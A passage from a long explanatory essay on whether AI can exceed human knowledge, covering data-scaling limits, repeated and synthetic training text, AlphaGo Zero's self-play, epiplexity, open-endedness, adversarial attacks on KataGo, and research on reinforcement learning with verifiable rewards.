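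For Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, the data term B/D^b is 410.7 divided by (3.6 × 10^13)^0.28, or about 0.066. For the whole estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens, it is about 0.036. Using all of that text would therefore lower the loss by about 0.03, and the loss can't fall below 1.69. Halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their refit has B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, so the same increase in text lowers the data term from about 0.023 to 0.011. In both versions, eight times as much text removes roughly half of the loss caused by limited text, but that loss is much smaller in the refit. Both versions also extrapolate far beyond the runs the DeepMind team used to fit the law, which had at most about 500 billion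 tokens, a six-hundredth of 300 trillion.

A fall of 0.03 can reflect large improvements on difficult tokens, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a difficult calculation. If a model raises its probability for the right result from 1% to 50%, its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.7, but its average loss falls by only 0.004. A fall of 0.03 could include several such improvements. Small gains in accuracy also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error in 13% of attempts, and at 99% it does so in 37%.

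The Chinchilla law predicts how much a model's loss will fall, but not which abilities will improve. A given drop in loss could come from better guesses about football scores and the names of minor celebrities, so the law can't show whether the remaining text would take a model past the human level.

Developers can also keep enlarging the model after the text runs out, which lowers the model-size term, A/N^a, but not the data term. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that with a fixed dataset of 300 trillion tokens, this could match the benefit of up to a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited text, after which progress would level off.

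### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much a model gains from repeated text, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. They expressed the answer as the amount of new text that would have done the same good:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Training a model on the same text four times is worth an estimated 3.7 times the distinct text, nearly as much as having four times the text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.6 times the distinct text, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16.4 times. Villalobos and colleagues stopped at five times the distinct text because going further would waste so much compute.

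Too much repetition can make a model worse, because it memorises the repeated passages and predicts new ones badly. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) shows this effect on artificial sequences from a random process with known probabilities. When a model read the same 2 million tokens about 65 times, its loss on new sequences reached a minimum and then rose by 2.0 to 5.4 on average, depending on the setting. A rise of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right next token about a seventh of the probability it gave at the minimum. With 140 million tokens from the same source, and therefore little repetition, the loss never rose by more than 0.004.

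Researchers have more recently asked how to avoid this when compute is plentiful but text is limited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the usual approach of making more passes with a larger model eventually overfits. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation, fixed the overfitting. The best setting was 30 times the standard one. The researchers also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss further. This resembles the vote among chess players, except that the models all learned from the same records and differ only through chance in training.

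With 200 million tokens of text, the combined method was projected to match the loss of the standard recipe trained on 5.17 times as much text. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single model an eighth of the group's total size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that the result depends on batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments to its parameters), which earlier work had mostly ignored. It also reports that the best possible result can take so many adjustments, one after another, that extra chips don't help, so a developer with a deadline has to accept a worse one.

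If the fivefold gain held for the largest models, it would offset less than two years of growth in demand at 2.4-fold a year. It is uncertain whether the gain would hold, since Qwen3's dataset is 180,000 times larger than 200 million tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* tested at most 3 billion distinct tokens and 1.5 billion parameters, and it warns that its conclusions may change for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4 is one such model.

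### Text that models write

Models can write text far faster than people can. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, which is close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. The question is whether other models can learn anything from this text.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that repeated training on model-written text can ruin a model. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the early models still wrote about buildings, but the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

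When each model is trained on the previous model's text, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes a thousand documents. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the next model can't learn it. Common facts survive, so the text becomes less varied over the generations. Each model also adds errors, which later models learn as if they were true. The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data.

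Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that developers have no reason to throw human text away. In their experiments, small language models trained on children's stories got worse from one generation to the next when each generation's text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to all the earlier data, including the human stories.

They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler model. If each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data is added to the old, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model. This is because each new batch is a smaller share of the growing dataset and so adds less error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... converges to π²/6, or about 1.64. But avoiding collapse does not mean the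 model improves, which it must do if synthetic data is to extend the supply of human text.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared web text, model-written text and mixtures of the two by training more than 1,000 language models. The model-written text either rephrased existing web pages or imitated textbooks. Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbook-style text alone gave clearly higher losses in many subjects. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably write better training text.

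These results fit Gerstgrasser's argument, because the useful mixtures kept most of the human text. But they cover only one generation of model-written text, and they measure how quickly a model learns, not how much it could eventually learn from a fixed stock of text. Early gains may also not predict later ones. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) found that models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic text improve in three phases as the data grows, and that the breaks between phases reflect the shift from common to rare knowledge.

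Many developers already train on such text. NVIDIA's dataset Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them written by models. For a later model, Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA gave a language model five instructions for rewriting good web pages and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens, according to Tramel. The dataset for Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, includes over 8 trillion that models generated. Nobody has published how well these models would have performed without the synthetic text, so these examples are evidence that the method is practical at this scale, but not of how much it helps.

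### Why stretching the supply leaves the source limit open

Repeating data and using stronger weight decay bring a model's predictions closer to the probabilities in human text, but don't change those probabilities. A model trained five times on the same authors' text only learns more precisely how often they are wrong. More accurate prediction could still help it outperform individual people, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave, but it can't supply an observation that nobody recorded.

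Rewriting existing text has a similar weakness. The French company Pleias trained a small model called Baguettotron on 200 billion tokens of synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, or 4 million tokens per article. Most of the content that isn't in the articles must come from the generator, which itself learned from human text. Such a system passes part of Javed's test because it could keep running without engineers, but it would keep rewriting the same articles.

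Model-written text can still be better than its sources. A model sampling at low temperature can leave out scattered mistakes, as the chess models did, and a second model can then train directly on the improved text. But rephrasing web pages provides no way to tell a correct new idea from a plausible error.

The standard measure of success is also unsuited to the question. Most of these studies scored models by their loss on unseen human text, and that loss rises when a model is right more often than the people who wrote the text, as in the Canberra example.

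## How rules and self-play teach what nobody wrote down

The rules of a board game provide a way to check whether a new idea is correct, which rephrased web pages do not. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and when they finish, a short program can work out who controls more of the board. A learner with access to that program can try a move that no person has played and find out whether it leads to a win.

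AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned in this way from the rules alone, without the human games that AlphaGo had started from.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training cycle that ran for three days without human intervention.

The cycle begins with a neural network that takes a position and gives each possible move a probability, P. It also estimates who will win, as a number from −1 (the player to move will certainly lose) to +1 (certainly win). Its parameters start at random values, so the moves it rates highest at first are no better than chance.

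Before the program plays a move, a search tests the network's proposals. It follows 1,600 possible lines of play on an imaginary board, using the rules to work out the position after each move. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √M / (1 + N)

Here N is the number of times the search has tried that move, M is the total for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through the move. The second term is large for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as N grows, so the search gradually concentrates on the moves that turn out well. Each line stops at the first position the search hasn't reached before, where the network makes a new estimate.

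Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quieter move 5%. The search tries the capture first, but a few moves later the capturing stones are in trouble, so the capture's estimated value, Q, falls. The search then turns to the quiet move and explores it in 1,200 of its 1,600 lines. Each move's new probability is its share of those lines, so the quiet move rises from 5% to 75%.

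The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner. Each position in the game then gets a grade, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Finally, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes the network when its estimate of the winner, v, is wrong. The second penalizes it when its move probabilities, p, differ from the search's, π. Language models are trained with the same kind of penalty, but their target is the next token in human text instead of the search's choice. The last term discourages large parameters, and λ sets its strength.

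AlphaGo Zero therefore learns by imitation too, but it imitates its own search, which usually plays much better than the network alone. Once the network has learned to propose the quiet move without searching, the next search can start from there and find something better. Because the search gets stronger whenever the network does, the network doesn't run out of things to copy, as it would if it imitated fixed experts.

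The program also needed to check that a new network was stronger before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 adjustments, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next 25,000 training games. To keep those games varied, the program chose each of the first 30 moves at random, favoring moves in proportion to how often its search had visited them, and it added random noise to the network's proposals throughout the game.

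### What it learned

During the three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, although that version had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, under the same time limits as the Lee match.

Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. They rated it against earlier versions on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

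| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | no | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | 3,055 |

Much of the program's strength came from searching during play. Without search, the network's rating was more than 2,000 points lower, below AlphaGo Fan's, as the last row shows.

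To compare self-play with human data, the researchers trained a network of the same design on games between strong human players. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, matching the player's choice about 60% of the time. But AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first day of training. Accuracy at predicting people is therefore a poor measure of skill above human level.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of human data. The human-trained network learned from the single move an expert chose in each position, while AlphaGo Zero learned from the probabilities its search assigned to every move, in games that kept improving. Another comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, although it also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero did not.

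Much of what AlphaGo Zero discovered was already in Go books. After three hours of training it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it was playing for influence and territory. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned in a different order from people, though, mastering ladders, which are long chases that can run across the whole board, only late in training, while human beginners learn about them early.

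DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network, kept those that were uncommon in human chess, and used them to choose practice positions for four leading grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that self-play produced ideas experts could use, rather than just faster calculation.

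### Why computation can teach something new

AlphaGo Zero's parameters came from a computation whose only inputs were the rules, the training program and some random numbers. A basic theorem of information theory seems to imply that such a computation cannot produce new knowledge. Let W be something in the world, X some data about it, and Y anything that a program computes from X. The data processing inequality states that

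I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I stands for mutual information, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, sharpening a photograph can't recover a number plate if the camera didn't capture enough detail to identify it.

A related result limits how much a computation can add to an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The increase can't be more than roughly the length of the computation's own program. The parameters of a program like AlphaZero take up megabytes, but a short training program and its random numbers are enough to reproduce them, so days of training added almost nothing by this measure.

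Both results are correct, and self-play doesn't violate them. The rules of Go contain no information about Lee Sedol's favourite opening, so AlphaGo Zero could not have learned it through self-play. But the rules do determine which moves win, just as the printed digits of a sudoku determine the missing ones. Someone who could compute without limit would learn nothing from seeing the completed sudoku, while everyone else has to work out the missing digits or be told them.

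Finzi and colleagues trace the paradox to this assumption of unlimited computation. For an observer with limited computing power, having a description of AlphaZero's training algorithm is different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours. Computation can reveal consequences of known rules that the observer couldn't have derived, but it can't supply missing observations. The rules of Go determine everything a player needs to know, whereas a medical simulator with the wrong biology would give the wrong answer however long it ran.

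### Measuring structure for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues define a quantity called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, to measure how much structure such an observer can learn from data. Imagine sending a dataset to somebody in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program that predicts the data, then send whatever information the recipient needs to correct its predictions. A more elaborate program takes more bits to send but leaves fewer corrections. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimizes the total:

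|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second part is the expected length of the corrections. The epiplexity of the data, S_T, is the length of P*. The expected length of the corrections left with P*, which the researchers call time-bounded entropy, measures how random the data looks to an observer with that much computing time.

An endless alternation of 0 and 1 has little epiplexity or entropy, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Coin flips have low epiplexity and high entropy. So does the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a small random number into a long sequence that looks random. Assuming that secure generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that running one greatly increases the apparent randomness for an observer with limited computing time. This shows that a fixed computation can add information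 in their sense, but not that the added information is useful.

Their proof about structure is weaker. It shows, under a similar assumption, that some kinds of data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. At that rate, squaring the length of the data would only double the guaranteed structure. The evidence that computation can create large amounts of structure therefore comes from experiments.

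Nobody can search through every possible program, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In the simpler method, they measure a model's loss on each batch of data before the model trains on it, then add up how far the loss at each step is above the final loss. If the loss averages 0.1 bits per token above its final level over a billion tokens, for example, the estimate is 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. Random data gives an estimate near zero because the loss never falls, and simple data gives a small estimate because the loss falls almost at once. Data with a lot of learnable structure gives a large estimate because the loss keeps falling for a long time.

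This method is only a heuristic. A more rigorous one trains a student model on data from a teacher model and adds up the differences between their predictions during training. It takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods ranked the datasets in the paper similarly, but Finzi and colleagues warn that they might not always agree.

In the clearest experiment, the researchers generated data from rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule updated every cell 48 times according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained models to predict the final row from the first, using three different rules:

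- Under rule 15, the pattern simply repeats. The models learned it quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy.
- Rule 30 produced results that the models couldn't predict at all, so the data had high entropy but no measurable epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produced a mixture of order and disorder. The models kept improving as they received more computing power, and the data had high epiplexity.

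The three programs were almost identical and took the same amount of computation to run. So a short set of rules can generate a great deal to learn, or only repetition or noise. Board games differ in the same way. A player can learn all the strategy in noughts and crosses in an afternoon, while people have studied Go for thousands of years.

A second experiment with rule 54 suggests why models learn structure at all. A model with little computing power couldn't work through every update, so it did better by predicting the final row directly, probably by learning how the larger patterns move and collide. With more computing power, it learned more of this structure, up to a point. Beyond that point, a model that worked through the updates one at a time predicted better, and the measured epiplexity fell abruptly. Go concepts such as influence and territory may serve a similar purpose, since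 they help a player who can't calculate to the end of the game and would be unnecessary with unlimited computing power.

To test whether this structure helps with other tasks, Finzi and colleagues further trained their two chess models, one that had learned from games with the final position last and one from games with it first, on new chess tasks. The position-first model, whose data had higher epiplexity, solved puzzles as well as the other and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. In another team's experiment with language models, a method that favoured text on which the loss was falling fastest produced higher epiplexity and better results on seven other tests. Web text had more epiplexity than the same number of tokens of chess games.

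These are correlations from a handful of cases, and the chess tasks were still about chess. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any given task, because it measures the amount of structure, not its content. A model could hold megabytes of knowledge about Go that are useless for anything else. Epiplexity explains how a page of rules can yield more than people knew, but not whether such rules can yield general intelligence.

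### An opponent that keeps pace

Epiplexity describes what a learner can extract from a given source of data. In self-play the source changes, because the program learns from games it generates. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round makes the program slightly stronger, which improves its games and lets the next network become more accurate.

An opponent of equal strength also makes the results informative. If a beginner plays a champion and loses 99 games in 100, each result carries only 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a game between equals. AlphaGo Zero's opponent was always close to its own level, so its task was neither hopeless at the start nor easy at the end. A fixed set of practice problems can't adjust to the learner in this way. Some researchers are trying to reproduce the effect outside games by having language models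 set their own tasks.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a definition of systems that keep producing something new to learn. They consider a sequence of outputs and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

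- **Novelty:** for any t and any later output T, there is an even later output T′ with a higher expected error, ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- **Learnability:** for any output T, seeing more of the earlier outputs lowers the expected error, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned that every pixel is random has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching the television to new, unrelated kinds of noise, it may stay novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A research laboratory can meet both conditions for a student who reads its papers in order, because each new paper may be surprising, but less so to someone who has read the previous ones.

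For AlphaGo, the outputs are the successive versions of the program during training. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for expert players, who find its moves surprising but can improve their results against it by studying them. It isn't open-ended for an average player, who would at some point stop being able to learn from it, or for a perfect player, who would never find it novel. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for anyone able to model that dataset, although it may seem so to people, who can't remember everything they read.

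### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues claim that any AI able to outperform every human at a wide range of tasks must be open-ended. They argue that human societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that no human could match would have to be capable of it too. They doubt that a fixed collection of human records could teach this, because records tend to preserve discoveries without the process that led to them. They accept that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, since any superhuman system will have trained on some total body of data, but they think it unlikely that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance.

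This conclusion does not follow from their definition alone. Open-endedness concerns how a system's outputs change over time, not how well it performs. Suppose DeepMind stopped training AlphaGo Zero and kept the final network. The program would still beat human champions, but it would no longer change, and an observer who studied it long enough would find nothing new. Another system could be just as static and still outperform every individual at every existing task.

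Hughes and colleagues could reply that discovery is one of the tasks people do well, so a static system would eventually fall behind. The argument would then be valid, but only because it defines superhuman intelligence to include endless discovery. The argument is also about exceeding humanity collectively, not each individual.

Because open-endedness depends on the observer, a system whose discoveries became too difficult for people to understand would no longer be open-ended for them, even though its abilities had grown. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence, and they think the system can be safe only if people can keep learning from it.

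Their argument makes more sense as the practical claim that a system will go beyond human knowledge sooner by generating and testing its own data than by studying any dataset people assemble for it. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for that claim in Go, but the paper presents no experiment that extends it to general intelligence.

### Where self-play stops working

AlphaGo Zero could test its moves only because the rules of Go are exact and take almost no time to apply. It played 4.9 million games and searched 1,600 lines before each move, which comes to about 1.6 trillion lines if a game lasts 200 moves. A robot that made one trial per second would need about 50,000 years to make that many.

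The goal must also be exact. Even the ordinary rules of Go were not precise enough, because human scoring methods don't give a definite result if a game ends before the players have settled who controls each area. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the program with a scoring system that can grade any final position. The change was small in Go, but a company or a hospital has no comparable formula for judging success. Silver and colleagues also say their method applies most directly to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. Related methods have reached human level or better in games with hidden information, such as StarCraft II and Stratego, though these games still have fixed rules and a clear winner.

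Skill learned through self-play is also limited to the game. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a 19-by-19 board and outputs probabilities for Go moves, so it cannot even express an answer to a legal question. The learning method is more general than the program it produces. AlphaZero used almost the same method for three games, but had to train separately on each. Hughes and colleagues conclude that self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce discoveries that combine insights from distant fields. DeepMind tried to address this narrowness with XLand, which trains a single agent on billions of variants of simulated games.

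Even within one game, self-play can leave large gaps in a program's skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, a strong Go program that learned by self-play. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but not by playing Go well. In its best-known attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it's too late to escape. Hughes and colleagues note that strategies of this kind are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

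A program that plays against itself mostly visits positions that it rates as worth reaching, so it gets little practice against strange plans that a competent player would reject. Its network's evaluations of the resulting positions can be badly wrong, and the search can't reliably correct them because it relies on the same network. Training the Go program KataGo against an attack that exploited this weakness didn't remove it, and new attacks still succeeded.

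These defeats matter because Go, with its exact rules and unlimited practice, is about as favourable an environment as a learner could have. If self-play leaves such gaps there, a high average score in a richer environment will be weak evidence of reliable ability. But another learning program found the weakness, not a human expert, so training against more varied opponents might expose many such gaps, although Wang and colleagues' attempts at defence show that closing them can be hard.

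### Ineffable Intelligence's plan

Ineffable Intelligence, the London company that Silver registered in November 2025, intends to apply learning from experience outside games. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* describes its goal as a system that learns endlessly and discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself. The company plans to use RL agents that learn continuously using world models. World models are internal simulations that predict the consequences of an agent's actions, which lets the agent look ahead much as AlphaGo Zero's search did using the rules of Go.

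Silver told *WIRED* that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, while systems that teach themselves are like a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. He said a superintelligence should be able to discover new forms of science, technology, government or economics. The company has raised $1.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British state fund, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*.

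Silver's earlier work supports part of this plan. His team's MuZero mastered Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules in advance, by learning its own model of how each game worked. But its training environment still applied the exact rules, responding correctly to every move and reporting the winner. An agent working on a power grid would have to learn its model from limited measurements, and its search might find plans that work in the model only because the model is wrong.

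The plan also needs substitutes for the clear result and the evenly matched opponent that Go provides. A simulator might supply them for some engineering problems, where a program can measure whether a design works. It's much less clear how to grade a new form of government, or who its opponent would be. In the spring of 2026 the company was working in secret, according to Folha de Pernambuco, so outsiders could judge the plan only by Silver's statements and his record. That record includes systems that play several games at a superhuman level, but none that became generally intelligent by learning from experience alone.

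## Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Tasks in mathematics and programming come closer than most to the exact scoring of Go. A short program can compare a model's final answer with the right one, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Developers therefore train language models on these tasks somewhat as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, by letting them make attempts and reinforcing the ones that succeed. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

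These models have already learned from trillions of tokens of mostly human text when reinforcement learning (RL) begins, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives the models new abilities or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably.

### How graded attempts change a model

Much of the published research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16. A grader gives each attempt a reward, r, of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a weight:

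w = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these weights. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, its weight is about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

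This makes some problems much more useful than others. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where p is the probability that each attempt succeeds. For groups of eight, the chance is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time and about 8% if it succeeds once in a hundred tries. If it succeeds once in a million tries, it could learn from only about one group in 125,000. This is why Patel thinks RL should start from a pretrained model, which already solves some problems.

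A grader can correct errors that pretraining preserves. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, a grader with the correct answer rewards "Canberra" every time, no matter how many people write "Sydney".

The grader checks only the final answer, and GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight. If a model makes a mistake, recovers and answers correctly, training reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a GRPO-trained model that wrote Python code for an algebra problem, got an error, revised the code but made the same kind of error, and then solved the problem by hand.

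### What many attempts reveal

To tell new abilities from better use of old ones, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If its success rate is one in a million, the chance is 0.03%. A single try would almost certainly fail in both cases, but 256 tries would usually show which is which.

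A benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over its problems, so the ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any try, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first model scores 1% with one try per problem and 92% with 256 tries, while the second scores 50% in both cases.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reversal in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The mathematics experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. RL improved the models' scores on a single try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the base models (the same models before RL) overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved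 about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its RL-trained version. In another experiment, the single-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones. A model trained by distillation, which uses solutions written by a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of tries.

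Averages can hide which problems a model gains and loses, so *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their starting models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 tries on some tasks. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model from a project designed for unusually long RL training, solved 48 problems on which its starting model had always failed, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 problems and lost 23.

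Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so in a strict sense no correct solution is entirely new to it. The dispute therefore only makes sense for a limited number of tries. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two adds an ability in practice, but raising it from 12% to 96% looks more like greater reliability. The increase from 12% to 96% happened on a hard graph-colouring task, on which an earlier ProRL model and its starting model both reached 100% with 2,048 tries.

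### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can also credit a model for lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Random guessing among these values would have a 99.98% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 256 tries. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with no RL reached a perfect score on this set with 8,192 tries.

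Dragoi and colleagues propose counting only the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. They applied this measure to five kinds of mathematics problem, using test problems that differed from the training ones. The base model solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1% in at least four fifths. After RL with a method designed to preserve variety, those figures rose to 34% and 23%. This is strong evidence that RL improves reliability, which Yue and colleagues accept, but it doesn't show whether RL enables a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve at all before.

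Checking the reasoning as well as the answer is a more direct way to deal with the problem of luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made from it with RL. The base model caught up as the number of tries increased when only the answer counted, but if the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test because its problems came out after the base model's training data ended. RL made less difference on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and none on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

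Wen and colleagues also explain how grading only the answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and the model uses each in half its attempts. The mean reward is 0.55, so sound attempts get an average weight of about +0.7 and flawed ones about −0.7, and training favours sound reasoning. The effect would reverse if a shortcut, such as a remembered answer, produced right answers more often than careful reasoning did.

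The main weakness of Wen and colleagues' comparison is the judge. Checking thousands of long solutions by hand was impractical, so they ran an 8-billion-parameter language model several times on each solution and checked some of its hardest judgements themselves. That model had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL, so it might favor solutions written in the style of RL-trained models.

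Yue and colleagues had also checked some reasoning by hand, on problems that the models solved in under 5% of attempts, and found less guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024 it did so for five of six, excluding one unclear case. Base models also overtook trained ones in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing therefore probably explains some of the reversals in contest mathematics, but not all.

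### Widening the range of solvable problems

If RL can make a model lose rare solutions, a longer run might in principle recover them. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among three actions. One is familiar and fairly good, one is familiar and useless, and one is better than both but rarely tried. On average, each update changes the score behind an action v in proportion to

π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)]

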